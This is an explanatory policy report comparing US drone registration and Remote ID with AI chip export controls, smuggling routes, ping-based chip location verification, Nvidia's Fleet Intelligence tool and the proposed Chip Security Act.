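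Each site also needs enough memory to hold the model and its working data. With a common training method, these take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes in this example. That would fill 14 chips that hold 80 gigabytes each, so a single chip in a spare bedroom is of little use.

Researchers are working on ways for sites to exchange updates less often. If sites exchanged them only once every 500 steps and the model still learned as well, the transfers in this example would take under three days. Large-scale training would then be much easier to hide, although each site would still need a group of expensive chips and a steady power supply. Running a finished model is already easier to spread across sites, because separate servers can answer different users without exchanging data.

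## Why did drone registration survive its opponents?

Drone registration survived because it cost owners very little and because Congress changed the law after a court struck the rule down. Weak enforcement also helped, but it explains more about Remote ID, a later rule that requires more of owners, than about registration itself. Either rule is fairly easy to evade deliberately.

### A five-dollar register

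By 2015 drones were reaching many people who had never had to think about air traffic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, responded by creating a national register. According to the FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015), hobbyists flew about 200,000 small drones in 2014 and were expected to buy another 1.6 million in 2015. The agency received 238 reports of potentially unsafe flights in 2014, and reports more than doubled after February 2015. Suspected drones interfered with firefighting aircraft at 13 wildfires in 2015, up from four the year before.

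From December 21, 2015, anyone flying a drone outdoors had to register if the drone weighed more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and less than 55 pounds. Hobbyists gave a name, postal address and email address, paid $5, and got one number to mark on all their drones. The registration lasted three years. Owners who ignored the rule risked civil penalties of up to $27,500, or criminal fines of up to $250,000 and three years in prison (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *More Than 45,000 Drones Have Been Registered With the FAA Already*).

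The FAA issued the rule without the usual public comment on a draft, arguing that sales were growing too fast to wait. But it had asked the public questions that October and taken advice from a task force. Many members of the Academy of Model Aeronautics, the main association of model-aircraft hobbyists, wanted the FAA to exempt all model aircraft because of their long safety record. Other commenters wanted no exemptions at all.

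The FAA waived the fee for the first 30 days, and nearly 300,000 owners signed up in that time, according to General Aviation News' *FAA registers nearly 300,000 drones* (2016). By February 2016 the total had passed 325,000, more than the 320,000 piloted aircraft registered with the FAA (Fortune, 2017). Registration started fast, but these totals don't show that most owners complied. The first 300,000 amounted to fewer than one registered owner for every five drones that the FAA expected people to buy in 2015 alone. The true compliance rate was higher, because some of those drones were too light to require registration and some buyers owned several, but nobody knows how much higher.

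### Taylor wins, and Congress replies

Section 336 of a law that Congress passed in 2012 barred the FAA from issuing "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The protection covered aircraft of up to 55 pounds flown only for fun, under a national hobby organisation's safety guidelines. Pilots also had to give way to manned aircraft and notify any airport within five miles.

John Taylor, a model-aircraft hobbyist in Washington, D.C., sued soon after the registration rule came out. The FAA argued that the law had always required owners to register aircraft, although the agency had chosen not to apply this to hobbyists before, and that registration improved safety. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments on May 19, 2017. Judge Brett Kavanaugh found that the rule created new duties, fees and penalties, so it was the kind of rule Congress had forbidden.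 "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," he wrote, as quoted in *DC Circuit Shoots Down Drone Regulations* (Spivak and Deeks, 2017). By then the register held 836,577 registrations, 764,830 of them from hobbyists.

The court ruled for Taylor on who could make the rule and took no view on whether the rule was a good one. Kavanaugh noted that Congress was free to change the law. Heritage Foundation's *Federal Drone Registry Declared Unlawful*, which welcomed the ruling, insisted that only Congress could rewrite a statute. In December 2017 Congress restored the registration rule through the annual defence act. Spivak and Deeks had expected this. The White House was asking for power to track and destroy threatening drones, and they doubted that a Congress willing to consider that would refuse to let the FAA keep a list of owners.

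Taylor also challenged the FAA's separate rules on flying small drones, arguing that the agency had no authority over any recreational model aircraft. The D.C. Circuit rejected the whole challenge in *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018), because the 2012 law plainly let the FAA regulate hobby aircraft that did not meet section 336's conditions. Later that year Congress repealed section 336, which permanently removed the opponents' best legal argument.

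### A number plate that broadcasts

Nobody on the ground can read a registration number on a drone 300 feet up. Remote ID is meant to solve this by having the drone continuously broadcast an identifying number, its position, altitude and speed, and its pilot's position over a short-range signal such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Owners of older drones can attach a module that broadcasts the take-off point instead of the pilot's position. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal, but the FAA does not generally let the public look up the owner's name.

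The FAA's draft rule of December 2019 would also have required network Remote ID, in which drones report over the internet to service companies that collect the data. The draft drew about 53,000 comments. The final rule of January 2021 kept the broadcast requirement but dropped the network one. Protest may have contributed, but the FAA said it had not anticipated many of the practical difficulties, according to *Drones* (2024), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

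Hobbyists also got places where they could fly without Remote ID, as long as they stayed in the same area as the drone and kept it in sight. Only schools, colleges and FAA-recognised organisations, such as the Academy of Model Aeronautics, can apply to set one up. These sites suit someone who flies home-built planes at a club field much better than someone who flies alone in a park.

The FAA relaxed both Remote ID deadlines, first giving manufacturers an extra three months, until December 2022. In September 2023, the day before the pilots' deadline, it told them that it might not penalise violations for another six months, and admitted that many would find complying in time "difficult or impossible". After March 16, 2024, pilots who did not comply faced fines or the loss of their pilot certificates, according to Flying's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect*.

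### The privacy case

Tyler Brennan, who owned the drone retailer RaceDayQuads, asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down Remote ID. He argued that the rule amounted to constant warrantless surveillance, violating the Fourth Amendment, and that the FAA had made it improperly. The court unanimously rejected all his claims in July 2022.

The court's main reason was that people nearly always fly drones in public. The judges held that a pilot who flies a drone in the open air has no reasonable expectation of privacy in its location, or their own, during the flight. The D.C. Circuit (2022) also noted that the rule did not permit or contemplate storing the data for later searches. Brennan feared that police would use the data that way, but he was challenging the rule as a whole, so hypothetical abuses were not enough to overturn it. Vacek, in *Brennan v. Dickson*, points out that the ruling leaves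 room for a future challenge by someone whose data officials actually use this way.

Dropping the network requirement probably made this case easier to win. The network version would have sent data on everyone's flights to a company from the start, whereas a broadcast that fades out after a few miles leaves no central record unless somebody builds a chain of receivers. The court might have upheld the network version too, but that would have been a harder question.

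The Academy of Model Aeronautics, the hobby's main organisation, stayed out of the case. Rupprecht Law, the firm of a lawyer for the challengers, complained that the academy had been "silent" and had done nothing to help. The academy could apply for exempt flying sites, so the rule threatened its clubs less than it threatened independent pilots. Its silence is consistent with the exemption having divided the opposition, though it may have had other reasons.

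### What police could do with it

For several years, Remote ID was of little use to police. GAO found that the tribal, state and local police it contacted knew almost nothing about it. An officer who picked up a drone's number had to ask an FAA agent for the owner's name. In January 2024 there were 25 of these agents nationwide, and they also worked on other matters, such as drug smuggling by air. They typically replied within 48 hours. Most drone flights last under 35 minutes, so a flight could end long before the officer learned who owned the drone.

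Officers with a receiver in range can read the pilot's position from the drone's signal and walk over, so they don't always need the owner's name. But they have to have the equipment and know that this is possible, and all seven police agencies that GAO asked said they needed owners' details in real time.

In late 2024, when people across the north-eastern United States were reporting mysterious drones, local police still could not search the register themselves, according to Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool*. The FAA had a working lookup tool by January 2026 and demonstrated it to police that March. The Department of Homeland Security had expected to finish a related app by August 2025, but GAO still listed it as unfinished.

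### How many owners comply?

The best figures come from ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-funded university study. In April 2025, 207,665 of 415,095 commercial registrations and 139,166 of 456,169 recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment. The researchers also put Remote ID receivers near airports and towns in Indiana and Florida and recorded thousands of flights between November 2023 and November 2024.

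Less complete evidence also suggests patchy compliance. Shortly before the March 2024 deadline, SkySafe, a company that tracks drones, tested products from seven manufacturers and expected five of them to miss it, which would make it hard for their customers to comply. Rupprecht Law later checked the FAA's older register, which some commercial owners still use, for drones from four makers. About 62% of these drones appeared not to comply, and hardly any were listed with an add-on module.

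| Measure | Result | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial registrations listing Remote ID | 50% | Owners may have stopped flying some of these drones |
| Recreational registrations listing Remote ID | 31% | Some hobbyists fly only at exempt sites |
| Drones from four makers on the older register that appear compliant | 38% | A narrow sample, and a missing entry doesn't prove a missing signal |
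| Detected flights that stayed at or below 400 feet, the usual legal limit | 78% | Receivers can't detect drones that don't broadcast |

None of these figures measures the share of flights that broadcast when they should. Measuring it would take radar or other sensors that can detect drones that aren't broadcasting. ASSURE thinks owners are slow to update their registrations, so the first two figures are probably too low. Even so, compliance with Remote ID is probably not close to complete.

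The altitude figure could overstate or understate violations. The rules let pilots fly above 400 feet near a tall structure, so some of the high flights were legal. But people who let their drones broadcast are probably more law-abiding than people who don't, so the figure may be too low.

### Drones that weigh 249 grams

The FAA's task force derived the weight limit from the harm a falling drone could do. It assumed that an object with 80 joules of energy has a 30% chance of killing a person it hits on the head. Kinetic energy is

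E = ½*mv*²,

where *m* is mass and *v* is speed. A 250-gram drone falling at 25 metres per second has ½ × 0.25 × 25² ≈ 78 joules, just under that level.

Manufacturers responded by building good drones that weighed slightly less than the registration threshold. The Chinese company DJI, which dominates the market, launched a 249-gram model in 2019 and has since given its Mini drones cameras and ranges that once required a much heavier drone. Hobbyists can fly them without registration or Remote ID, but the exemption does not cover commercial flights.

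The limit's effect is clear among the drones that ASSURE detected. Of the 2,187 that researchers could classify by weight, 708 (32%) were in the class below 0.55 pounds. Only 55 were in the next class, which goes up to one pound, although numbers rose again for heavier drones. The 708 light drones broadcast anyway, but many others presumably don't, so the real share of light drones is likely to be higher.

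Making drones light enough to avoid registration is evasion by redesign, but it partly served the rule's purpose, since a lighter drone does less damage when it falls on someone. The redesign is less reassuring for aircraft. The Mini 3 Pro, which weighs under 250 grams, was one of three models that flew above 500 feet disproportionately often. Agricultural pilots had opposed any exemption in 2015, warning that birds can break through a cockpit windscreen. The birds they cited weighed 1.6 to 5.1 pounds, roughly three to nine times the 250-gram limit, so their evidence did not really settle whether the smallest drones could do the same.

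Exempting light drones from registration does the most harm to the goal of identifying pilots. The privacy group EPIC told the FAA in 2015 that small drones are better for spying on people unnoticed, and a weight limit based on the danger from falling objects doesn't address that risk. The right threshold depends on the harm it is meant to prevent, which also makes it difficult to set thresholds for AI chips.

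### DJI's no-fly zones become warnings

For years DJI's software used geofencing, a virtual boundary around places such as airports, to stop its drones from flying where they could cause trouble. The FAA never required this. On January 13, 2025, DJI replaced these barriers in the United States with on-screen warnings that pilots can ignore.

ASSURE predicted more flights into restricted airspace as a result, but its data collection had ended before the change. The prediction is plausible because another DJI limit, on altitude, visibly affected flights in the same data. The company's app stops drones at about 1,640 feet by default. Of 6,037 flights, 1,354 went above the legal limit of 400 feet. Fifty-one peaked between 1,600 and 1,650 feet, compared with nine in the 50-foot band just below, and only one went above 1,650 feet. Those 51 pilots had ignored the law and kept climbing until the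 software stopped them, although programs that remove the limit are available online.

Few people want to fly a small drone that high, so this doesn't prove that a stricter built-in limit would hold as well. Still, the built-in limit controlled careless pilots much better than the legal limit did. But it depended on the manufacturer's willingness to keep it. DJI could withdraw its no-fly zones without anyone's permission, which left pilots solely responsible for staying out of restricted airspace.

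### The rules in 2026

Hobbyists still have to register and use Remote ID, and the government is adding rules rather than removing them. *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the FAA was considering a process for restricting drone flights near certain fixed sites. Congress had called for such a process ten years earlier.

The network idea may also return, at least for companies that fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. Broadcast signals carry ten miles at most, and commercial operators told GAO they need live data over much larger areas. The FAA says a forthcoming rule on such flights, Part 108, will settle how to provide that data. The rule was still under federal review on December 3, 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

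In November the Transportation Department set up a process for federal agencies to deploy equipment that can detect, disable or take over unauthorised drones (Newsweek, *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats*, 2026). Unlike Remote ID, this equipment doesn't need the pilot's cooperation. A hostile pilot can evade Remote ID by building a drone that broadcasts nothing. Justice Department officials told GAO that Remote ID could still help them tell registered drones from ones that might have a criminal purpose, but this works badly while so many harmless drones also broadcast nothing.

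Remote ID can catch people who don't think to hide. ASSURE recorded one drone that took off near a fast-food restaurant in Terre Haute, Indiana, and flew over a federal prison and then a county jail while broadcasting its position. The researchers called the flight suspect but could not check whether the pilot had permission.

### Low cost or light enforcement?

Registration may have lasted in large part because the FAA rarely enforced it. The agency delayed Remote ID twice, and police had no quick way to find a drone's owner. Hobbyist registrations also fell from 764,830 in 2017 to 456,169 in April 2025. That drop overstates the loss of interest, because no registration had yet expired in 2017 and ASSURE suspects that the FAA later changed how it counts. But some owners probably let their registrations lapse, and the FAA never contacted them about it.

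Light enforcement can't explain the legal history, however. Taylor sued within weeks of the rule's publication, and Brennan sued more than two years before pilots had to use Remote ID. Both objected to the rules themselves, before officials had any record of enforcing them harshly. Lax enforcement also wouldn't have brought registration back after the court struck it down. Congress had to vote for that, and the safety case was easy to understand. A drone over a wildfire can ground firefighting aircraft. In December 2023, a drone hit a sightseeing helicopter carrying three passengers near Daytona Beach. The helicopter landed safely, with about $60,000 in damage.

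Becker's condition suggests why the low cost mattered so much. Suppose registering costs a hobbyist $10 in money and time, and the fine for not registering is $500, far below the maximum. Registering is then worthwhile if the chance of a fine is above 2%. If a Remote ID module costs $100, the chance has to be above 20%. Weak enforcement therefore reduces compliance much less when the rule is cheap to follow. The actual chance of a fine for not registering may have been below even 2%, and Tyler's review suggests that risks this small hardly affect behaviour. Many of the 300,000 who registered in the first month probably did so because the request seemed reasonable and took a few minutes.

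The effect of the concessions is harder to judge. Exempting some flying sites and dropping the network requirement removed two likely sources of anger, but Remote ID arrived with so many delays that leniency may have done as much to limit opposition. There is good evidence that owners will accept a cheap register, but much weaker evidence that they would accept strict enforcement of a tracking rule, because the FAA has never tried fining large numbers of ordinary hobbyists whose drones don't broadcast.

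## How are AI chip export controls evaded, and can location checks catch it?

In the best-documented smuggling route, middlemen buy AI chips legally and resell them to China. A location check could expose part of that trade. It would do very little to catch Chinese-owned companies that buy chips in permitted countries, or customers in China who rent chips over the internet, because in both cases the chips can stay at the address the buyer declared.

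### US controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, limited chip sales to China. Nvidia then designed weaker chips that fell just below the limits, and BIS tightened them a year later. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* likens the tiers to classes on a train, with China and others "left on the platform". The Trump administration dropped the framework that May.

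Washington later decided to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip but no longer the company's best, to China itself. Legal sales should make smuggling less profitable. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, argue that the sales help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term but do not seem to be slowing China's effort to develop its own chips.

### Resale, subsidiaries and rental

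AI chips often change hands several times before anyone uses them. Most of those sold abroad come from factories outside the United States, and a chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), as saying that each of these sales is an opportunity for smuggling.

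Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four US federal cases since 2025 that follow the same pattern. Prosecutors describe smugglers using shell companies and false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

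Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace likely routes for chips into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi also examined who owns a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips and was already under US scrutiny.

A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary in a country where they are freely available, including the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported in November 2026 that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners. A sale between two companies in California is not an export, so this may not break any rules, even if engineers in China can use the chips remotely.

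A Chinese AI company can rent chips instead of buying them, for example by paying a data centre in Malaysia for time on its chips and sending work to them over the internet. Ansari listed this among the gaps in export rules, and in November 2026 the government tried to close it.

### The remote-access rule

BIS (2026) issued a rule meant to stop anyone from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips. It took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to foreign companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or any other place under a US arms embargo.

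The rule applies according to a company's ultimate parent, so it also covers a Chinese company's subsidiaries abroad. But data centres may struggle to find out who their customers really are, because smugglers could hide behind shell companies when they rent chips, as they already do when they buy them.

The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS said "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Buyers with US headquarters are exempt, but exporters must report sales to them. Smugglers may switch to a country that is not on the list, much as cryptocurrency miners changed countries after China's ban. In early December the rule was about two weeks old, so it was too early to tell whether they had.

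### How many chips get through?

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers got over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Tavenner attributes the figure only to "one estimate" and gives no range. Feldgoise explains how researchers make such estimates, mentioning statistical models by CNAS and by Epoch AI, a research group. Court cases and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum for the total. Researchers use the models to allow for schemes that nobody has found.

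That second step largely decides the answer. If *K* is the number of chips in known schemes and *u* is the share of smuggling that remains hidden, the total is

*K* / (1 − *u*).

Feldgoise says it makes a big difference whether the hidden share is 50% or 90%. The total is twice the known number at 50% and ten times at 90%, so the same evidence can support totals that differ by a factor of five.

The value of known sales gives a rough check on the figure of 450,000 smuggled chips. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which argues for tracking, puts the money made from smuggled chip sales at $2.5 billion. At the Russian deal's price, which works out at $37,500 per chip, that would buy about 67,000 chips, or 15% of 450,000. If the $2.5 billion covers all known sales, about 85% of the smuggling must be hidden, which is possible but near the top of Feldgoise's range.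 Prices also vary, and the foundation may have left out some known cases, so the estimate probably can't be more precise than "hundreds of thousands".

Sastry and colleagues' figures imply that each AI chip draws 1.25 kilowatts, so 450,000 of them would draw about 560 megawatts, as much as a very large data-centre campus. But US officials can't use this electricity demand to find the chips, because they can't inspect meters in China and the Chinese authorities have no reason to help them.

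### Locating a chip by timing its replies

GPS is poorly suited to verifying where AI chips are. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake a GPS position and that satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre. IAPS instead favours ping-based location verification, which relies on the time signals take to travel. In optical fibre they cover about 200,000 km per second, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum.

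A complete system would work like this.

1. A registry lists each chip, the place where its owner says it is, and a public key that matches a secret key inside the chip.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number, then sends back the result.
4. The landmark stops the timer and uses the public key to check that the right chip signed the right number.
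5. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.
6. Other landmarks do the same. Each result draws a circle on the map, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of them.

If the signal travels at speed *v* and the reply takes time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2.

Dividing by two accounts for the journey there and back. For a reply that takes 10 milliseconds (0.01 seconds), the limit is 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 km. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km.

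Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, where there is a landmark. The Chinese island of Hainan is over 1,900 km away, so a signal through fibre would need at least 19 milliseconds to get there and back. If the chips reply in 2 milliseconds, they are within 200 km of the landmark and can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. The verifier can establish this without knowing which building they are in.

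A chip's owner can delay a reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make the reply arrive before the signal has had time to travel. The owner therefore can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore just by changing the timing of its replies. A chip that really is in Singapore may still fail the test if the network is congested. Congestion can only add time, so the verifier can ping the chip many times and use the fastest reply. If every reply is slow, the owner has failed to prove where the chip is, but the chip is not necessarily in China.

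The secret key stops a smuggler from leaving a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for chips in Shenzhen. The computer can't sign the random numbers itself, so it has to forward each one to Shenzhen, which takes too long. Each number has to be new, or the chip could sign answers in advance for the computer to store.

A smuggler who extracts a chip's key can still cheat by having the computer in Singapore sign the numbers. If every chip has its own key, extracting one helps with only that chip, unless someone finds a flaw that exposes the keys of a whole chip model.

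### How accurate is it?

IAPS estimates that such methods locate a device to within about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the method and conditions. CSET puts the best case at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 32 km and back, so even a small delay in a router can make the estimate inaccurate. Cables also rarely run in straight lines, which adds to the travel time.

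How much this matters depends on distance from China. The margin is generous in Singapore but very small in Hanoi, which is about 130 km from the Chinese border. A landmark in Hanoi would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China. Placing more landmarks near borders would help, but somebody has to install, protect and maintain them.

A verifier could get tighter location estimates by assuming typical internet speeds, which are below fibre's physical limit of about 200,000 km per second. But IAPS warns that an adversary could then reply sooner than the verifier expects by using dark fibre, meaning spare cable that carries nobody else's traffic. Assuming the full 200,000 km per second removes that advantage. A microwave link through the air would still beat the check, because its signals travel at nearly 300,000 km per second and a 10-millisecond reply could come from 1,500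 km away. A government might build such a link, though few smugglers would.

IAPS distinguishes between showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country and locating an unknown chip. The first is much easier, because the owner wants to prove it and only a fast reply counts as proof. In the second, an uncooperative owner can distort the location estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS therefore recommended in 2024 that chip companies start with the first, which it thought would probably need only software and no new hardware in the chip.

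### CSET's comparison of methods

In September 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, the most thorough comparison of tracking methods so far. They judged five families of methods by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The fifth family, geolocation, has three main types.

| Method | What it relies on | Met all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
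| Physical inspection | A visit to the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | Hardware that the owner sends in | No |
| Video inspection | A view of the site over video | No |
| Inventory tools | Records of the operator's equipment | No |
| Geolocation by GPS | Satellite signals | No |
| Geolocation by network | The networks the chip connects to | No |
| Geolocation by pinging | Reply times to trusted servers | Yes |

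Feldgoise told Tavenner that all the rejected methods fell short on security, and that some were also weak on accuracy or verifiability.

The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips the two remaining methods would be expected to find per dollar. Pinging found at least as many per dollar as physical inspection in every scenario, probably because inspectors have to travel to every site they check, while another ping costs almost nothing once the system is running. CSET also notes that pinging scales better as companies install more chips.

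Such a one-sided result suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on one convenient assumption, but it doesn't mean that pinging would find most smuggled chips. The scenarios are calculations, and real smugglers may find tricks that none of them includes.

CSET calls the cost of location checks "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had been more optimistic in 2024, estimating that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The two assessments aren't quite comparable, because CSET recommends a central system backed by physical inspections, and inspecting data centres around the world could easily cost more than $1 million by itself.

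CSET recommends initially letting companies use any method that meets the four criteria, then deciding after a testing period whether to require a particular one. It also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. This would help because each seller in a chain of middlemen can currently leave the problem to the next. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

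### What pinging would miss

CSET warns that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. A ping accurate to 20 miles can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. It also doesn't show who is using a chip, so it is nearly useless against remote rental. Voltgrid News adds that a well-resourced adversary might make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

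| Route | Where the chip ends up | What a location check could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Resale through middlemen | China | The chip is missing from its declared place |
| Chinese-owned buyer abroad | Often a permitted country | Usually nothing |
| Rental over the internet | A permitted country | Nothing |

Even for resold chips, a location check would rarely show that a chip is in China, because a smuggler can keep it off the internet or block its replies. The verifier then learns only that the chip has stopped replying. That is still a useful lead, particularly if a thousand chips from one shipment stop replying in the same week. But chips also stop replying when they break down, go into storage or move to a network with no outside connection.

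An invented example shows how much these innocent cases matter. Suppose a system tracks a million chips, and smugglers have diverted 50,000 of them. The system flags 80% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 3% of the others. It would produce 40,000 correct flags and 28,500 false ones, so 58% of the flags would be right. If the controls worked and smugglers diverted only 10,000 chips, the system would produce 8,000 correct flags and 29,700 false ones, so 21% would be right. Inspectors would waste a larger share of their visits as smuggling declined, unless they could use other evidence to decide where to go.

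BIS would have to follow up these leads with limited staff. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as "extremely constrained". BIS currently relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and checks on foreign buyers. Feldgoise told Tavenner that enforcement can't stop all smuggling, and that the aim is to find and break up the large rings. Location checks would help by producing leads and forcing smugglers to spend money on evading the checks. Feldgoise thinks the added cost could deter some smuggling but calls the exact amount "unknowable".

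### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that it says lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. According to Nvidia, the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

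The announcement gave no start date and no list of the chips it covers, as Voltgrid News pointed out. Nvidia also hasn't explained what will happen to a company that refuses. It didn't say how many chips are in use in total, so we can't calculate what share the 100,000 GPUs represent. They amount to less than a quarter of the 450,000 chips that smugglers may have taken to China in two years.

According to Nvidia's technical description of the tool, the customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads data such as temperature, power use and errors, but can't change any settings. It also collects the GPU's measurements of its own firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. The GPU signs these measurements with a key that traces back to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Customers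 can run the check every day or on demand.

Passing this check, called attestation, is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia chip exists and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, but not of where the chip is. Nvidia's technical description of Fleet Intelligence does not explain how the tool locates a chip. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that it uses data from the server and communication delays. If trusted servers measure the delays and the chip signs each reply, Fleet Intelligence could work much like the system CSET recommends. If it mainly passes on what the customer's own server reports, it is closer to the inventory tools CSET rejected.

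Attestation also works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The tool can monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but can't attest to them. Blackwell chips did not reach customers in large numbers until 2025, so nearly all the chips smuggled in 2024 must have been too old for attestation to catch, even if every customer had used it.

Fleet Intelligence also depends on customers installing it. A shell company that buys servers to resell them is unlikely to install it, and may not count as a neocloud. The requirement is more likely to catch a rental company that secretly sells some of its own chips, because those chips would stop reporting. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking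 Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

Nvidia first described the software as an "opt-in, customer-installed service", but made it compulsory for one group of customers less than a year after launching it. People who wrote to NIST about the Clipper chip feared this kind of change, although here a company imposed the requirement, while Congress was considering a law on location checks. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

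Some buyers may willingly accept the tool, which is free, if it helps them get chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new licensing rules put honest customers through another layer of checks. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approved. This fits IAPS's 2024 argument that proof of location could reduce the need to put whole countries under licensing rules.

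BIS would have good reason to want stronger proof before offering such a bargain. Nvidia makes the chips, profits from selling them and runs the service that checks them. To avoid this kind of conflict of interest, CSET wanted a third party to run the servers.

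## Who objects to tracking AI chips, and how good are the objections?

Chip companies and their trade associations have led the opposition to the Chip Security Act, which would legally require location checks on exported AI chips. Their warnings about backdoors and kill switches are a poor match for the bill's text but a much better match for some of the proposals that might follow it. The text would do less to prevent those proposals than supporters claim.

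### What the act would require

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not published the act's final wording. A complete version dates from that June, when Huizenga (2026) proposed adding the act to the House's defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether the chip has gone illegally to China, another country under a US arms embargo, or anywhere else that Commerce lists. The requirement would also cover later sales, such as one Malaysian company reselling chips to another, but not a chip already abroad that stays with the same user.

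Commerce could choose among several methods and vary them by region and by company:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic attestations that every chip is accounted for, from a US company that keeps continuous control of the chips, its subsidiary, or another body Commerce trusts
- ping-based location verification
- anything else that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

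| Time after the act becomes law | What Commerce does |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Starts assessing possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Tells Congress which ones it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publishes draft rules |
| 1 year | Issues final rules and requires the mechanisms |
| 2 years | Reports on possible improvements, then again each year for three years |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | May require improved mechanisms |

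If the president signed the act at the end of 2026, the main duty would start by the end of 2027. The first improvements might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

The act covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, and it excludes chips inside the United States. Under its interpretation clause, the act may not be read as directing Commerce to require location checks that would need physical changes to the hardware, or any mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that meaningfully weakens its cybersecurity.

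### From a House bill to the defence bill

Eight House members from both parties introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. By July, lawmakers were moving to add it to the annual defence bill along with two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would bar companies for at least 18 months from selling China chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

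On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval needed. Both chambers still had to pass the final defence bill, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so the act was very close to becoming law.

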